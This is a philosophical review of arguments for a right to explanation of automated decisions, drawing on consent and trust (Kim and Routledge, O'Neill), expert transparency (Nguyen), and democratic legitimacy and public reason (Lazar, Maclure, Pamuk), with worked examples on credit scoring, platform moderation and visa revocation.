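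Cordasco and Véliz hold that when institutions owe thick explanations, they owe them on grounds of legality, fairness and trust. Vredenburgh also appeals to fairness and legitimacy to show why self-advocacy matters, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. But the two views can still lead to different conclusions. On Cordasco and Véliz's view, if Behm's employers used a test that screened out people with a mental illness, they would owe him an explanation on grounds of fairness, and perhaps of law, whether or not it helped him plan his career. Owen might be owed much less if he had no reason to suspect unfairness and the publisher had promised him nothing, even though the decision mattered just as much to him.

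The objection leaves most of Elia's right to know intact, because that right covers many things besides decisions. The factory's owners can tell the neighbours what comes out of the chimney without first discovering any criteria, and the factory will run just as efficiently once the neighbours know.

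## The argument from consent and trust

Someone who applies for a credit card usually has to tick a box agreeing to the company's terms. Kim and Routledge base their defence of a right to explanation on this act of consent. While Elia and Vredenburgh start from what people need information for, Kim and Routledge ask what a company must be ready to tell people if their agreement is to give it permission to use their data. They argue that this includes explanations after the event, because nobody can adequately explain many uses of data beforehand.

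### Why consent to data processing is hard to inform

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people, before processing their data, who will process it, how, for how long and for what purpose. Where an organisation relies on consent, people must give it freely and unambiguously. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) observes that in practice this generally means a privacy policy and a box to tick. To meet ethicists' stricter standard of informed consent, the organisation would have to fit the information to the person, help her understand it and think it over, and avoid putting hidden pressure on her. These conditions are hard to meet even for trained professionals who deal with people face to face.

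Better design could ease these problems, but it could not supply information the organisation does not have. Kim and Routledge describe a man who complained to a manager at Target, an American retailer, that it was sending his daughter coupons for baby clothes while she was still at school. She was pregnant, and Target's software had inferred this from her online activity. Even if she had read and accepted terms that let Target use her browsing to choose offers, she could hardly have foreseen that inference.

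Companies use machine learning to find patterns that they cannot list in advance. They also find new uses for old data. People who use Google's reCAPTCHA prove they are human by picking out traffic lights or bridges in photographs, and their answers may help train image recognition for driverless cars or military drones. *Consent as a compositional act* describes a similar difficulty in health research, where purposes change as knowledge progresses and researchers are often unsure whether they have valid consent to reuse archived data.

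The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related point about medicine in a 2003 article, which Kim and Routledge quote. She calls the quest for perfectly specific consent "doomed to fail" because a surgeon can always add detail to the description of an operation, and the patient will eventually stop taking it in. The most anyone can hope for is consent based on a reasonably honest account that leaves out nothing of major importance. If more were required, hardly anyone would ever have given valid consent to surgery.

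*Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from the BBC's Reith Lectures, argues that consent matters because it shows that a transaction did not depend on deception or coercion. Even a timid or thoughtless choice can show that. A patient does not need every detail, but she needs some way of finding out more. *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer* quotes O'Neill's term for this, "extendable information", which means easy access to the more specific facts behind what the patient was first told.

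### Consent as a four-part relation

In symbols, Kim and Routledge's four-part account of consent is:

A consents to B's doing φ to A under explanation ψ.

In the credit card example, A is the applicant, B is the company, φ is collecting and processing her data, and ψ is the company's description of this processing in its terms. Her consent permits only what ψ covers, so agreeing to a creditworthiness assessment does not permit the company to sell her salary details to advertisers. Consent can also change the duties of third parties. *Advance research directives* points out that once A has consented, a bystander no longer has any duty to stop B.

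A person's consent counts only if they are reasonably well informed about what they are consenting to, so the ordinary idea of consent already includes a right to an explanation in advance. But if they are consenting to inferences and uses that nobody can foresee, the company's explanation will be incomplete however honestly the company writes it.

A company might try to get round this by asking people to accept whatever risks there turn out to be. Kim and Routledge allow that a person can perhaps agree to that, but they deny that such an agreement is good enough. They cite the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which makes everyone who initiates, directs or engages in a medical experiment personally responsible for the quality of the subjects' consent. Their own solution is to add an assurance to the incomplete explanation:

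1. Where a company may use people's data in unpredictable ways, their consent is incomplete without an assurance of trust.
2. A company's readiness to respect a right to explanation afterwards is unique in helping to give that assurance.
3. So a right to explanation afterwards uniquely helps to complete informed consent.

The first premise depends on a comparison with promising. Someone who makes a promise invites trust, and it would be wrong for her to breach it. Similarly, a company that asks for consent to something it cannot fully describe invites people to trust it with the rest. Kim and Routledge think this explains why Mark Zuckerberg was right to speak of a breach of trust after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users.

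One might object that people tick the box without trusting anybody, and O'Neill gives this some support. People's choices are good evidence of trust when they have alternatives, but show neither trust nor mistrust when they have none. Those who mistrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, whereas a man who needs a website to find work may accept its terms while expecting the worst. But a promise binds the person who makes it even if the other party doubts that she will keep it, and an invitation to trust could bind a company in the same way.

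It is harder to say what the company has promised. Kim and Routledge argue that it has committed to following the rules that people can reasonably expect. These rules plausibly forbid selling medical data to an employer. Whether they also require the company to explain itself depends on the second premise.

Kim and Routledge also contrast algorithms with a simple, safe operation, which they think a surgeon can describe more or less completely beforehand. This fits badly with their use of O'Neill, who holds that medical consent is never fully specific either. Treating the difference as one of degree would be more consistent. Patients would then also have a claim to an explanation afterwards when something unforeseen happens, a claim few doctors would now dispute.

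### The kind of trust people can have in a company

Philosophers widely agree that trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do something. A accepts a risk by relying on B's discretion, and is optimistic that B is competent and has some positive commitment to A in the matter. Philosophers disagree about what that commitment has to be.

Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, which began much of the modern discussion, argues that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. This helps to separate trust from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been inconvenienced but not betrayed, because he was not walking for their benefit. In Karen Jones's later version of this kind of account, when we trust someone, we are optimistic that their goodwill and competence extend to the matter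 at hand, and we expect them to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them.

It is natural to expect goodwill from friends, but Kim and Routledge think it is often unreasonable to expect a company to care about its customers. O'Neill makes the same point about many other relationships. For example, a student may trust an examiner to mark her paper fairly even though she knows he dislikes her.

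Kim and Routledge therefore adopt the participant-stance account of trust from Richard Holton and others. It draws on P. F. Strawson's discussion of attitudes such as resentment and blame, which people take towards those they regard as responsible for their conduct. On this account, to trust someone is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Kim and Routledge add that such trust is reasonable only if the other party shows it is ready to answer for its failures, and giving an explanation is one way to do so.

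That addition matters more to the argument than the choice between the two accounts. A person can take the participant stance towards a firm that would never answer her letters, so the stance alone does not show when trust is justified. And a defender of the goodwill account could agree that someone who means well will explain herself after causing harm. The participant stance mainly helps Kim and Routledge explain how people can trust an organisation that has no feelings towards anyone.

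### Explanations after harm and explanations on request

Kim and Routledge derive two rights from the need for assurance. One is the right to a remedial explanation, which belongs only to people whom a company has harmed or wronged by using an automated system. Their example is Jamie Hansson, whose Apple Card credit limit was a twentieth of her husband's. After the case drew publicity, Goldman Sachs replied that it did not make decisions based on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge consider this reply far too general, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex can still disadvantage women through other data that correlate with it. They think Hansson was entitled to know how and why the system had produced such different results, including which features of her data it had used.

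They show what this could involve using a linear model, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics. A general explanation lists the factors with the largest weights, while a specific explanation lists those with the largest impact on one person's result. A factor's impact is its weight multiplied by the difference between that person's value and the average.

The bank's rule from earlier illustrates the difference. It gives an applicant 60 points, plus 5 for each year in her job and minus 20 for each recent missed payment. If the average applicant has six years in her job and 0.5 missed payments, the average score is 60 + 30 − 10 = 80. A woman with one year in her job and no missed payments scores 60 + 5 − 0 = 65, which is below the 70 she needs. Compared with the average, her short employment lowers her score by 25 points and her clean record raises it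 by 10. A general explanation might begin with the heavy penalty for missed payments, although she has none. As Kim and Routledge acknowledge, separating the contributions of different factors is much harder in a neural network.

Kim and Routledge give two reasons why a company that wrongs a customer should explain what happened as well as pay compensation. First, a customer who does not know what went wrong cannot identify who should correct it or what they should correct. Second, a genuine apology includes an account of what the apology is for. This account need not satisfy a computer scientist, but it has to be the kind of thing a wrongdoer would say to a victim, which rules out blaming the algorithm.

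However, the remedial right may be hard to use if only people who have suffered harm can demand an explanation. Hansson alleged discrimination, and the gap between the two limits gave her good reason to suspect it but did not prove it. A company can refuse to explain on the grounds that no harm occurred, and the customer may be unable to show otherwise without that explanation.

Kim and Routledge's second right, to an updating explanation, partly solves this. They say the remedial right would be nominal without it. A person can claim the updating right without having been harmed or even suspecting harm. They imagine an MBA student who has used a job-search website for a year. She learns that Google adjusts its results to people's past online activity, and she reads in a newspaper that algorithms can discriminate against women and minorities. She begins to wonder whether she can still trust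 the job site. She is entitled to ask how it has processed her data since she accepted its terms and how this has affected the jobs it shows her.

A remedial explanation helps people seek redress, while an updating explanation lets them decide whether to opt out. Kim and Routledge compare the student with a patient who has agreed to let a surgeon remove some tissue. If a researcher later wants to study the tissue, a use that neither patient nor surgeon could have foreseen, the patient should be able to refuse. They also compare data subjects with shareholders, who do not manage the company's assets themselves but are entitled to regular information from those who do.

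Kim and Routledge extend the updating right to people about whom the company has made no decision, such as those whose answers to reCAPTCHA helped to train a system. Someone who objects to military drones needs to know whether her answers are contributing to them. But they accept that one record among a billion has almost no effect on the finished model, so there may be no point in explaining what hers did.

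That concession suggests a limit to what the argument supports. The student consented to the processing of her data, so the company has to update its account of where the data went, what it inferred from them, and what it used the inferences for. A rejected borrower often wants to know instead why the bank thinks a year in a job is too short. If the bank processed her data as it said it would, her consent might be well informed even though the rule was unjustified, and she would need another argument to show that the bank must defend the rule.

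### Audits, liability and certification

If something other than explanation could give the assurance, a company could complete its customers' consent without explaining anything. Kim and Routledge rule this out in their second premise by calling readiness to explain unique. But elsewhere they describe it as a fitting sign of commitment that is "perhaps not exhaustive". They also suggest that giving a right to explanation to a trusted third party, such as the government, could reassure people as the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of a drug reassures patients, most of whom could not say how the drug works.

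Certification of that kind is a serious alternative where somebody can check the results. A regulator could test a scoring system on thousands of past cases before allowing a bank to use it. Peters (2024) similarly argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that requiring full transparency from an AI system before trusting its outputs in science may be too demanding, since human scientists also draw conclusions that may turn out to be wrong. But a certificate describes how a system generally performs, and a system that performs well can still refuse someone a loan because of somebody else's debts.

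If the law makes a bank pay for every loss that its errors cause, the bank has a reason to look for errors, whatever its customers believe about its character. Kim and Routledge call it naive to trust a company permanently because it will compensate its customers if something goes wrong. Their objection is strongest when people do not notice their losses. A man who is refused knows that he has something to complain about, but the student cannot know about the jobs that the website never showed her. A law could make the company prove that it had treated her properly. This would give the company a strong incentive to keep good records, but it would help only people who complained.

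An auditor can find patterns that no single customer could see. O'Neill doubts that this settles whom to trust, because someone then has to ask whether the auditors are trustworthy, and no further layer of checking will end such questions. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, makes the same point about regulators, who may become too friendly with an industry that could later employ them.

Explanations are not necessarily better evidence than audits, because the company writes its own explanations and the customer usually cannot check them. Kim and Routledge describe trust as a Bayesian attitude, one that should change with the evidence. On this view, an explanation should increase a customer's trust only if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to produce it.

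Suppose 80 of every 100 lenders are careful. Because plausible explanations are easy to write, 95 per cent of the careful lenders and 90 per cent of the careless ones can give one. That makes 76 careful lenders and 18 careless ones, so a customer who receives a plausible explanation should raise her estimate that her lender is careful from 80 per cent to 76/94, or about 81 per cent. If an independent auditor checks the explanations against the lenders' records, and only 20 per cent of careless lenders can produce one that passes, the same 76 careful lenders but only 4 careless ones will have an approved explanation. A customer who receives an approved explanation should then raise her estimate to 95 per cent.

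So explanations and audits may work best together, and both can give general assurance that a company behaves well. Explanations are harder to replace when people need to decide whether to withdraw their consent. Even if an auditor certified that a company uses data lawfully and securely, the woman who objects to drones would still not know whether to stop helping the company, because a general standard is unlikely to include her personal objection. This supports a right to know how one's data is used more firmly than a right to the reasons for a decision. For decisions, the argument seems to show only that companies owe people some adequate assurance, and that an explanation is often a good way to give it.

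### Where nobody asks for consent

A welfare agency that checks claims with software does not let claimants refuse the check and keep their benefits. A police force that uses a program to decide which streets to patrol does not ask residents for their consent. Kim and Routledge concede that, other things being equal, a right to explanation "loses much of its normative ground" where consent is unnecessary or where someone is justified in doing without it.

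The argument is therefore strongest for services that people can easily leave, such as social networks, and weakest for institutions that can stop someone's income or put her in prison. Vredenburgh's argument covers nearly the opposite cases, because it applies to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. A welfare claimant who wants an explanation never gave her consent, so she would do better to appeal to her interest in informed self-advocacy.

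The problem also arises in the private sector. Consent has to be voluntary, and a man who must accept a testing company's terms to apply for almost any job in his town has little real choice. An explanation afterwards can fill a gap in what he knew when he agreed, but it cannot remove the pressure he was under. The GDPR also allows organisations to process data on several grounds besides consent, such as the need to perform a contract or comply with a legal duty. If these grounds are also good moral reasons for processing, many banks and employers could say that they never depended on consent.

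Kim and Routledge could reply that trust matters even where consent does not. A claimant depends on the agency, its published rules lead her to expect certain treatment, and she can reasonably resent officials who ignore those rules. That seems right, but the duty to explain would then come from the agency's power over her and its public role, not from her agreement. Kim and Routledge also propose that the public needs to understand important algorithms to make informed decisions about policy, though they admit that this might stretch the analogy with informed consent.

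A medical case suggests that the duty to explain does not rest on consent alone. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency without her consent. When she wakes up, they surely owe her an account of what they did, and it would be strange to think they owe her less than they owe a patient who agreed beforehand. If anything, she needs the account more, because she is only now learning of the operation.

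### O'Neill's worry about transparency

O'Neill, whose work on consent Kim and Routledge use to support their case, is also a well-known critic of transparency. O'Neill's Reith Lectures describe British public bodies publishing more about themselves while reports of public mistrust increased. This is weak evidence that openness causes mistrust, since many other things changed in the same years. O'Neill also doubts that people really trusted less than before, because they still relied on the professions they complained about to pollsters. The criticism is more persuasive when it explains how openness could do damage.

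Deception harms trust more than secrecy does. Close relatives do not usually tell each other everything about their finances or health, and patients trust doctors partly because doctors keep secrets. Publishing more information does not prevent lying, and it may encourage evasion. A head teacher who knows that a pupil's family will read a reference may make it bland rather than accurate. Large amounts of unsorted information also make it harder for people to tell what is true, especially when they cannot find out who first made a claim or question that person.

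O'Neill wants people to have information that they can check and trace to a source. She also thinks those who must account for their work should report to others with enough time and experience to judge it. Goldman Sachs's statement about gender fails this test. Anybody could read it, but Hansson could not find out whether it was true or, if it was, what else had caused the difference between the two limits.

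Like O'Neill, Kim and Routledge think that "disclosing everything" is unlikely to help, and they judge an explanation by whether it enables people to place or withdraw trust reasonably. O'Neill mainly criticises league tables, performance targets and mass publication, which differ from a truthful answer to one customer's question. But the criticism adds that the customer, or somebody acting for her, must be able to test the answer, a condition that Kim and Routledge do not develop.

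Without such a test, an explanation can simply be a way to influence people. Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that the "indifference view" of manipulation best explains how revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can manipulate people. On this view, roughly, a manipulator influences others without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons. For example, a lender might try out ten explanations on its customers and keep the one that produced the fewest complaints. Even if that explanation were entirely true, the lender would be using it to stop people from complaining.

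### Nguyen on experts and public reasons

Nguyen develops O'Neill's remarks into a more detailed argument about experts who must justify their work to the public. Many of an expert's reasons are unavailable to people without the same training. Some depend on technical knowledge, and others on trained perception. For example, an experienced paediatrician may see at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that the baby needs urgent attention, even though no simple rule describes the combination. If experts have to give reasons that non-experts can assess, they will be under pressure to change what they say or what they do.

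Experts may continue to act on their real reasons and invent others for the record, which is the deception O'Neill feared. If someone can check the record, experts may restrict themselves to actions they can defend in public. In the worst case, they adopt the public standard as their own goal and stop using their expertise. Nguyen's examples include Charity Navigator, an American organisation that for much of its existence judged charities chiefly by how little they spent on overheads. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting their internal costs, sometimes so far that they could no longer work effectively. Donors thought the measure was sensible because they did not know enough about running a charity to see what was wrong with it.

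Nguyen chooses cases like this to show transparency at its most intrusive, but does not want to abolish it. Experts who work out of sight can be careless, biased or corrupt, and outsiders often cannot tell corruption from a subtle judgement. Nguyen thinks public scrutiny is more likely to be worth the harm it does when the stakes are high and the people under scrutiny lack some of the relevant expertise.

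COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, meets both conditions. Its developers must decide, for instance, whether to use information about defendants' social and economic position, which may improve the predictions but seems to conflict with equality before the law. The developers are experts in machine learning, but there is little reason to think they are also experts in fairness.

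The argument applies only indirectly to automated decisions. A scoring model has no trained perception to suppress and does not become evasive when watched, but the people who build and use it might respond to scrutiny in these ways. A bank may stop using a factor that predicts repayment because it would be embarrassing to explain. If the factor is an applicant's postcode, dropping it could be a very good result.

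The problem is more worrying when a social worker can overrule a program's recommendation about a family only if she records a reason the family can follow. If her real reason is an impression from a visit, she may make up another or let the recommendation stand. A duty to explain only the human decision would then increase the program's influence. Cordasco and Véliz's objection concerned decisions whose criteria emerge as they are being made, but Nguyen's can apply even when the goal is fixed and only the expert's reasons are hard to state.

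This gives some reason to distinguish between explaining a rule and explaining every exercise of judgement. The agency can reasonably be required to explain how its program works and what data it used about the family. For the social worker's decision, it may be better to have an experienced colleague review her reasons than to require her to state all of them in terms anyone could assess. The family would then have to trust the colleague, which is a real drawback if they already have reason to distrust the agency.

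### Rights that stay in the background

Elia considers a different objection, to rights as such. Some feminist philosophers and virtue ethicists think the language of rights treats people as separate individuals with competing claims. Friends who trust each other seldom mention their rights, and someone who insists on them has usually stopped trusting. By this reasoning, a right to know would turn customers and companies into opponents.

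Elia replies that an instrumental right to know expresses concern for people's welfare and does not make the relationship hostile. Such rights can remain "silent or invisible until they are needed". A customer who deals with her bank for twenty years without asking for an explanation loses nothing by having the right to one.

Elia also thinks that lasting trust in a company depends on respect for such rights. The management writers assumed that openness would be profitable because it would win customers' trust, but Elia answers that good advertising may attract customers more effectively. People develop trust by comparing what a company tells them with what they learn elsewhere. Superficial disclosure may impress them at first, but they will trust the company less once they discover how much it left out. A company that discloses only what is profitable therefore cannot reliably keep their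 trust. This is plausible for customers who have other sources of information, but many people never discover what a company omitted.

The reply works better for the person who holds the right than for the person who owes the explanation. O'Neill's head teacher writes a bland reference because somebody might read it. Nguyen likewise regards constant scrutiny as intrusive even without formal sanctions. An employee may think about the right every time she writes a note in a file, even if the customer never notices it. That is a reason to define narrowly what people can demand. Elia's own rule partly does so, since it requires a company to disclose only information that would help someone protect a basic interest.

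A remaining question is whether trust that depends on evidence is really trust. O'Neill observes that people do not need to trust when they have guarantees or proofs. If the student examined every use of her data each evening, she would rely mostly on her own checking. She would still have to trust the records, but she would leave little to the company's discretion. Almassi (2025), in *Glass Hospitals*, similarly stresses that discretion is important to healthy trust between health experts and the public.

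But trust can respond to evidence without constantly demanding it. A man who would stop trusting his brother if he caught him stealing can still trust him now, though not if he searches his brother's pockets after every visit. O'Neill also holds that well-placed trust grows out of asking questions and seeing how well people's claims hold up. Kim and Routledge's updating explanation can fit this pattern, because people receive it only if they ask, and most will probably ask rarely. The student might ask once, get an answer that she or an adviser can check, and then use the site for another year without thinking about it.

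If she felt she had to ask every week, she would have stopped trusting the site, and not necessarily by mistake. Kim and Routledge admit that some companies make their money by monitoring people, influencing their emotions and selling their data, and that a right to explanation would not fundamentally change this. An explanation may help such a company's customers most by persuading them to leave.

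## The argument from public authority

Some philosophers base a duty to explain automated decisions on the relationship between citizens and the government they elect, rather than on individual consent. They argue that people who govern must do so in ways that others can find out about and challenge. On this view, officials who use software to check welfare claims owe the public an explanation, even if claimants never agreed to the software and never ask how it works.

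### Kant and Bentham on publicity

The idea is older than computers. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle the agent acts on, is incompatible with publicity. Suppose a ruler plans to keep treaties only while they suit him. He has to hide this plan, because no other state would sign a treaty with him if it knew. Kant reasoned that a plan must threaten everyone with injustice if it can succeed only in secret because everyone would resist it once they knew. He added that a plan can pass this test and still be unjust, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway.

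Jeremy Bentham defended publicity for its effects. In *An Essay on Political Tactics*, written around 1791, he argued that legislators are more likely to do their duty if the public can watch them, and that voters choose better when they know how their representatives have behaved. He answered the objection that most people are unfit to judge politics by saying that they will judge their rulers anyway, and that secrecy only leaves them with worse evidence. He allowed exceptions, for example when publicity would help an enemy or needlessly injure innocent people.

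Bentham's argument would lose most of its force if officials behaved perfectly in secret. The most developed recent argument for publicity is meant to apply even then.

### Power that governs

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution functions. A government department that decides visa applications governs in this sense, and so does a large video platform that decides what its users may post.

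Platforms have acquired this power in two ways. Governments have made them the main enforcers of some laws, especially copyright law, by making them liable for pirated material unless they promptly block it. Where no law applies, or nobody enforces it, companies write their own rules. Software also lets fewer people control more decisions. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The head of the company that makes it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, anyone who wanted to do that had to go through legislatures and courts. Millions of platform decisions about individual posts can together change what a country talks about, even if each one matters little.

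Suppose a music teacher posts a lesson that includes ten seconds of a famous recording, and the platform's software removes it. The lesson is one of 1,000 videos that each have a 10 per cent chance of infringing copyright, so about 100 infringe and 900 do not. Each infringing video left online costs the platform £100 in legal liability, and each lawful one removed costs it £1 in lost advertising. Leaving them all up would cost the platform £10,000 and removing them all costs it £900, so it removes them. If each wrongful removal also costs the person who posted the video £50, the full cost of removal is £45,900, of which the platform pays only £900.

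This is why Lazar expects platforms to enforce copyright too strictly, and in effect to rewrite copyright law without anyone's permission. The teacher might receive a truthful notice that the software had found a possible match, but neither she nor anyone else could learn from it that the platform removes nine lawful videos for every infringing one it catches.

### From legitimacy and authority to publicity

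Lazar holds that governing power needs justification even when those who have it use it well, because it is in tension with three democratic values. It threatens liberty by exposing people to wrongful interference, and relational equality by placing some people above others. It may also leave a community unable to shape the terms of its shared life. A sufficiently good end can outweigh these objections, but only if less objectionable means would not achieve it.

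A platform that removes the right videos must also exercise its power in the right way, which Lazar calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to exercise it, which Lazar calls proper authority. Procedural legitimacy means staying within limits, following clear rules that people know in advance, treating like cases alike, letting people see the evidence against them and defend themselves, and answering for failures. Similar concerns appear in discussions of procedural justice in courts that use AI. Proper authority to govern comes from democratic authorisation, so even a wise and kind dictator lacks it.

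Lazar derives a publicity requirement from these standards: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. The simplest reason is that people cannot hold officials to rules without knowing whether the officials follow them. Lazar also argues that publicity is part of living as equals, because relations between people depend partly on how those people understand them. On this view, citizens who cannot tell whether their government treats them as equals do not have equal standing.

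That may be too strong, since an office that secretly gives every applicant the same treatment does seem to treat them equally. But only the officials know this, and they could stop tomorrow without anyone else noticing. The applicants depend on the officials' goodwill, and that dependence is an inequality even if the officials never exploit it.

The argument from public authority compares authorising someone to govern in secret with consenting without knowing to what. People also cannot withdraw an authorisation if they do not know whether it is still in force. Lazar imagines a town that uses software to pick 100 litter constables at random. The software notifies each of them privately and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot show that she has any right to do so, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. One could say instead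 that she has authority but cannot prove it, like a police officer who has lost her badge. Even so, her authority is useless until she can prove it, because the passer-by has no more reason to obey her than to obey an impostor.

Lazar doubts that users authorise a platform by accepting its terms, because the data one person agrees to share may reveal things about others who have not consented, and because users often have no reasonable alternative. In an earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar adds that even a well-run rival would not fully solve the problem. A careless platform could then claim that its users had a real choice, but only because its competitor had paid for careful moderation.

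### What the platform would have to explain

Lazar does not think publicity requires a technical account of how a model works. In the case of the teacher's video, the public would need to know which rule the software applies and whether that rule is consistent with the law, which in many countries allows short quotations for teaching. It would also need to know what evidence counts as a match and whether a record company's channel gets the same treatment as a teacher's. Finally, it would want to know whether the result is robust, because if the same video would have stayed up in another format, its removal was partly luck.

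The platform would also have to identify the people responsible. Somebody decided how certain the software must be before it removes a video, and saying "the algorithm did it" hides that choice. Finally, Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from the decision back through each body that authorised it, and ultimately to the public. For copyright, the trail would lead to a statute, and people could compare what the platform does with what the statute allows.

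Publishing general principles does not fully explain how a system makes particular decisions. Lazar makes this point about chatbots, which enforce rules when they refuse requests. A refusal might come from a separate filter, the original model or later training, and it may be unclear how it relates to the company's published terms. Lazar welcomed Anthropic's publication of a "constitution" for its model Claude, but noted that outsiders still could not see how Claude applied it.

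### Duties to the public and duties to each person

Lazar calls this argument complementary to Vredenburgh's. On Vredenburgh's account, the teacher holds the right because the decision affects her interests, and she can choose whether to use it. The duty Lazar describes is owed mainly to the political community, so even a citizen who has never posted a video can ask whether the platform governs properly. The teacher cannot release the platform from this duty by saying she does not care.

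The two duties also require different explanations. The teacher wants to know what happened to her video. The platform must be able to explain any removal to the public if called on, but it doesn't have to write an account of each one. Showing that the system as a whole meets the standards is often enough, especially when each decision matters little but their combined effect matters a great deal. The teacher must be able to use the explanation she gets, perhaps with help, while an explanation for the public only has to satisfy a reasonably competent citizen. Lazar thinks democratic citizenship demands some effort, and that nobody could fairly expect an explanation tailored to each person's abilities.

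Sometimes the public has a complaint about a decision when the person it affects does not. Suppose a man uploads a pirated film and the platform removes it under a rule that no legislature authorised. He has lost nothing he was entitled to, but on Lazar's view everyone else can still object that the platform has taken a power that was theirs to give.

Evidence that satisfies the public may still not help an individual. Suppose the platform removes a million videos a month and an independent audit finds 99 per cent of the removals correct. The public might reasonably accept this system, but it would still remove 10,000 lawful videos a month, and the audit would not tell the teacher whether hers was one of them. Lazar's standards give her some protection because legitimate procedures let people see the evidence and respond to it, so the public can insist that the platform explain removals to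 the people affected. But she would depend on the public to insist, whereas she could claim Vredenburgh's right herself.

### Public reason and the limits of the human mind

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure derives a similar duty from John Rawls's idea of public reason. Rawls held that citizens who disagree about religion and morality should settle basic political questions by reasons that all of them could accept. Citizens cannot judge whether a reason is acceptable until they know what it is. Maclure argues that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify their automated decisions when these affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

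Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) shows how this argument could apply to a private firm. Some landlords refuse tenants because of their religion. If a rental agency trains a scoring model on those landlords' past decisions, the model may reproduce their bias without anyone at the agency intending it. Binns argues that a bias a landlord could not defend under public scrutiny is also unacceptable in a model.

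Maclure mainly disputes the argument from the limits of the human mind, a version of which appeared earlier in the review by Zerilli and colleagues. On this argument, society accepts a judge's stated reasons without being able to inspect her brain, so it might seem unfair to expect more of software.

Maclure replies that this compares one brain with one artificial neural network and ignores the institutions in which people reason. A court hears both sides, gives its reasons and allows appeals. Although these procedures don't reveal what went on in the judge's head, they give other people a chance to find and reject bad reasons. Lazar similarly argues that an institution can show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used without analysing anyone's private motives. Peters adds in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give a reason often feel bound to act in line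 with it later. A loan officer who tells applicants that she refuses people with recent missed payments will probably try to do so consistently. A program that generates explanations for a model has no such effect on the model.

The reply convincingly answers the claim that human and automated decisions are equally opaque, but it doesn't clearly show that software itself must be explainable. If hearings and appeals can make up for our inability to see how people decide, other institutions might do the same for software. Maclure agrees that institutional solutions are often more trustworthy than technical ones. For example, a medical regulator could publicly justify approving a well-tested diagnostic program even if no one could explain an individual diagnosis. Doctors similarly prescribed lithium for decades on evidence that it worked, without being able to explain how.

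Lazar accepts that opacity can be tolerable in medicine, where trials can measure accuracy and a doctor's interests are usually aligned with the patient's. Neither is true when a court detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be rearrested. Nobody can find out what he would have done if he had been released. Content moderation is a mixed case. Independent lawyers can re-examine a sample of the videos that a platform removed for copyright and count the mistakes. But if the rule forbids hateful posts, reviewers may disagree about what is hateful, and the error rate will depend on whose definition they use.

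Some writers also question whether public reason is the right standard. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg criticise public-reason versions of the right in general. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects to Binns's appeal to values that nobody could reasonably reject, because it leaves citizens to receive justifications instead of arguing about them. Lazar accepts that officials' reasons may have to meet Rawls's standard, but thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them.

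### What makes a government's explanation a good one

Pamuk judges explanations by how much power they give people and how much they give others over those people. The main example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searches foreign students' social media accounts for posts that support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and the department revokes the visas of students with matching posts. According to news reports, it revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The department did not show students the evidence or explain how it used the tool.

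It could have given each student a counterfactual explanation, for example that she would have kept her visa if she had not used two particular phrases. Other students could act on that only by censoring themselves, so the explanation would give them some power to keep their visas but also give the government power over what they said. Pamuk sees the same danger in child protection. If a program told parents that they could keep their child by moving house or entering treatment, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

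The department could instead disclose how the model works, including the phrases it weights most heavily. If verses from the Quran were among them, people would suspect bias, but only specialists could establish what the weights meant. Governments often hire such specialists from the companies that build the systems. Pamuk therefore fears that technical transparency mostly empowers experts whom the public cannot hold to account.

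Pamuk proposes a system-level justification instead, in which officials defend a system's purpose, what it optimises, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and who gains and loses. For the visa policy, officials would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as training examples, and how they weighed wrongful revocations against missed sympathisers. The platform's ratio of nine lawful videos to every infringing one is also a fact about the system as a whole. People can argue about that ratio without special training, although no explanation of a single case would reveal it.

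Pamuk's best evidence comes from England in 2020, when the government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to set grades from each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. According to Pamuk, the government's account of its aims, which included limiting grade inflation, let people trace the unfair results to particular choices. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. The government's explanation probably helped people decide whom to blame for the results, but it may not have caused the protests, because students already knew that their grades had fallen.

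Pamuk uses the case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate by race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic, so Pamuk thinks it would have met Lazar's standards. People condemned it because it favoured private schools, which was a political judgement about fairness. The criticism is partly unfair, because Lazar also wants the value judgements in a system's design made public so that citizens can reject them. But it shows that a government can have proper authority and follow its own rules without answering the most important question, which is whether the system is fair.

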